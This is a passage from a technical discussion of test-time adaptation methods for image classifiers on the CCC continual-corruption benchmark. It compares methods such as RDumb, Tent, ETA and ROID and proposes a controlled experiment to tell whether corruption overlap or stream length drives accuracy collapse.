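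All such resets return to a model that may itself be nearly useless. The paper's own method addresses this by weakening the pull towards the original weights as the unadapted model's entropy rises. Combined with ASR, it improved on ROID with ASR by about 1 point on average with a ResNet-50. The method relies only on high entropy as a warning sign, so it can't detect when the unadapted model is confidently wrong.

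Progress on CCC has otherwise been modest. *Distilling Image Prototypes for Guided Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) reports that its new method scores 51.2%, 40.7% and 9.4% on the three difficulty levels, compared with 49.3%, 38.9% and 9.6% for RDumb (2023).

### Separating overlap from stream length

There is still no comparison with a stream of single corruptions as long and as hard as CCC. A fair comparison could use two new streams of 7.5 million images, made from the same photographs with the same crops and flips. One stream would have single corruptions and the other would have pairs drawn from the same corruption types, with each type appearing equally often. Severities would be set so that the unadapted model scored about 34% at every point in both streams. A target of 17% would exclude more of the milder corruptions.

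Both streams should switch abruptly from one setting to the next. CCC can move smoothly between corruptions at constant difficulty only because it overlaps them. A stream of single corruptions would have to fade out one corruption, such as fog, before introducing another, such as blur, so the images in between would be almost clean.

The tester would then run the unadapted model, normalisation alone, Tent, ETA and RDumb on both streams, with several corruption orders, and record accuracy after 75,000, 750,000 and 7.5 million images. If ETA gained less on pairs than on single corruptions from the beginning, overlap would be hindering adaptation. If its gains were equal at first but it collapsed after, say, one million images on pairs and five million on single corruptions, overlap would be making errors accumulate faster. If it collapsed at the same point on both, that would suggest that the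 collapse depends on the stream's length and is unaffected by overlap.

Normalisation alone carries nothing over from earlier in the stream, so this part of the experiment would need only a few thousand images per setting to show whether the 2.9-point difference remains when crops, difficulty and corruption types are the same.
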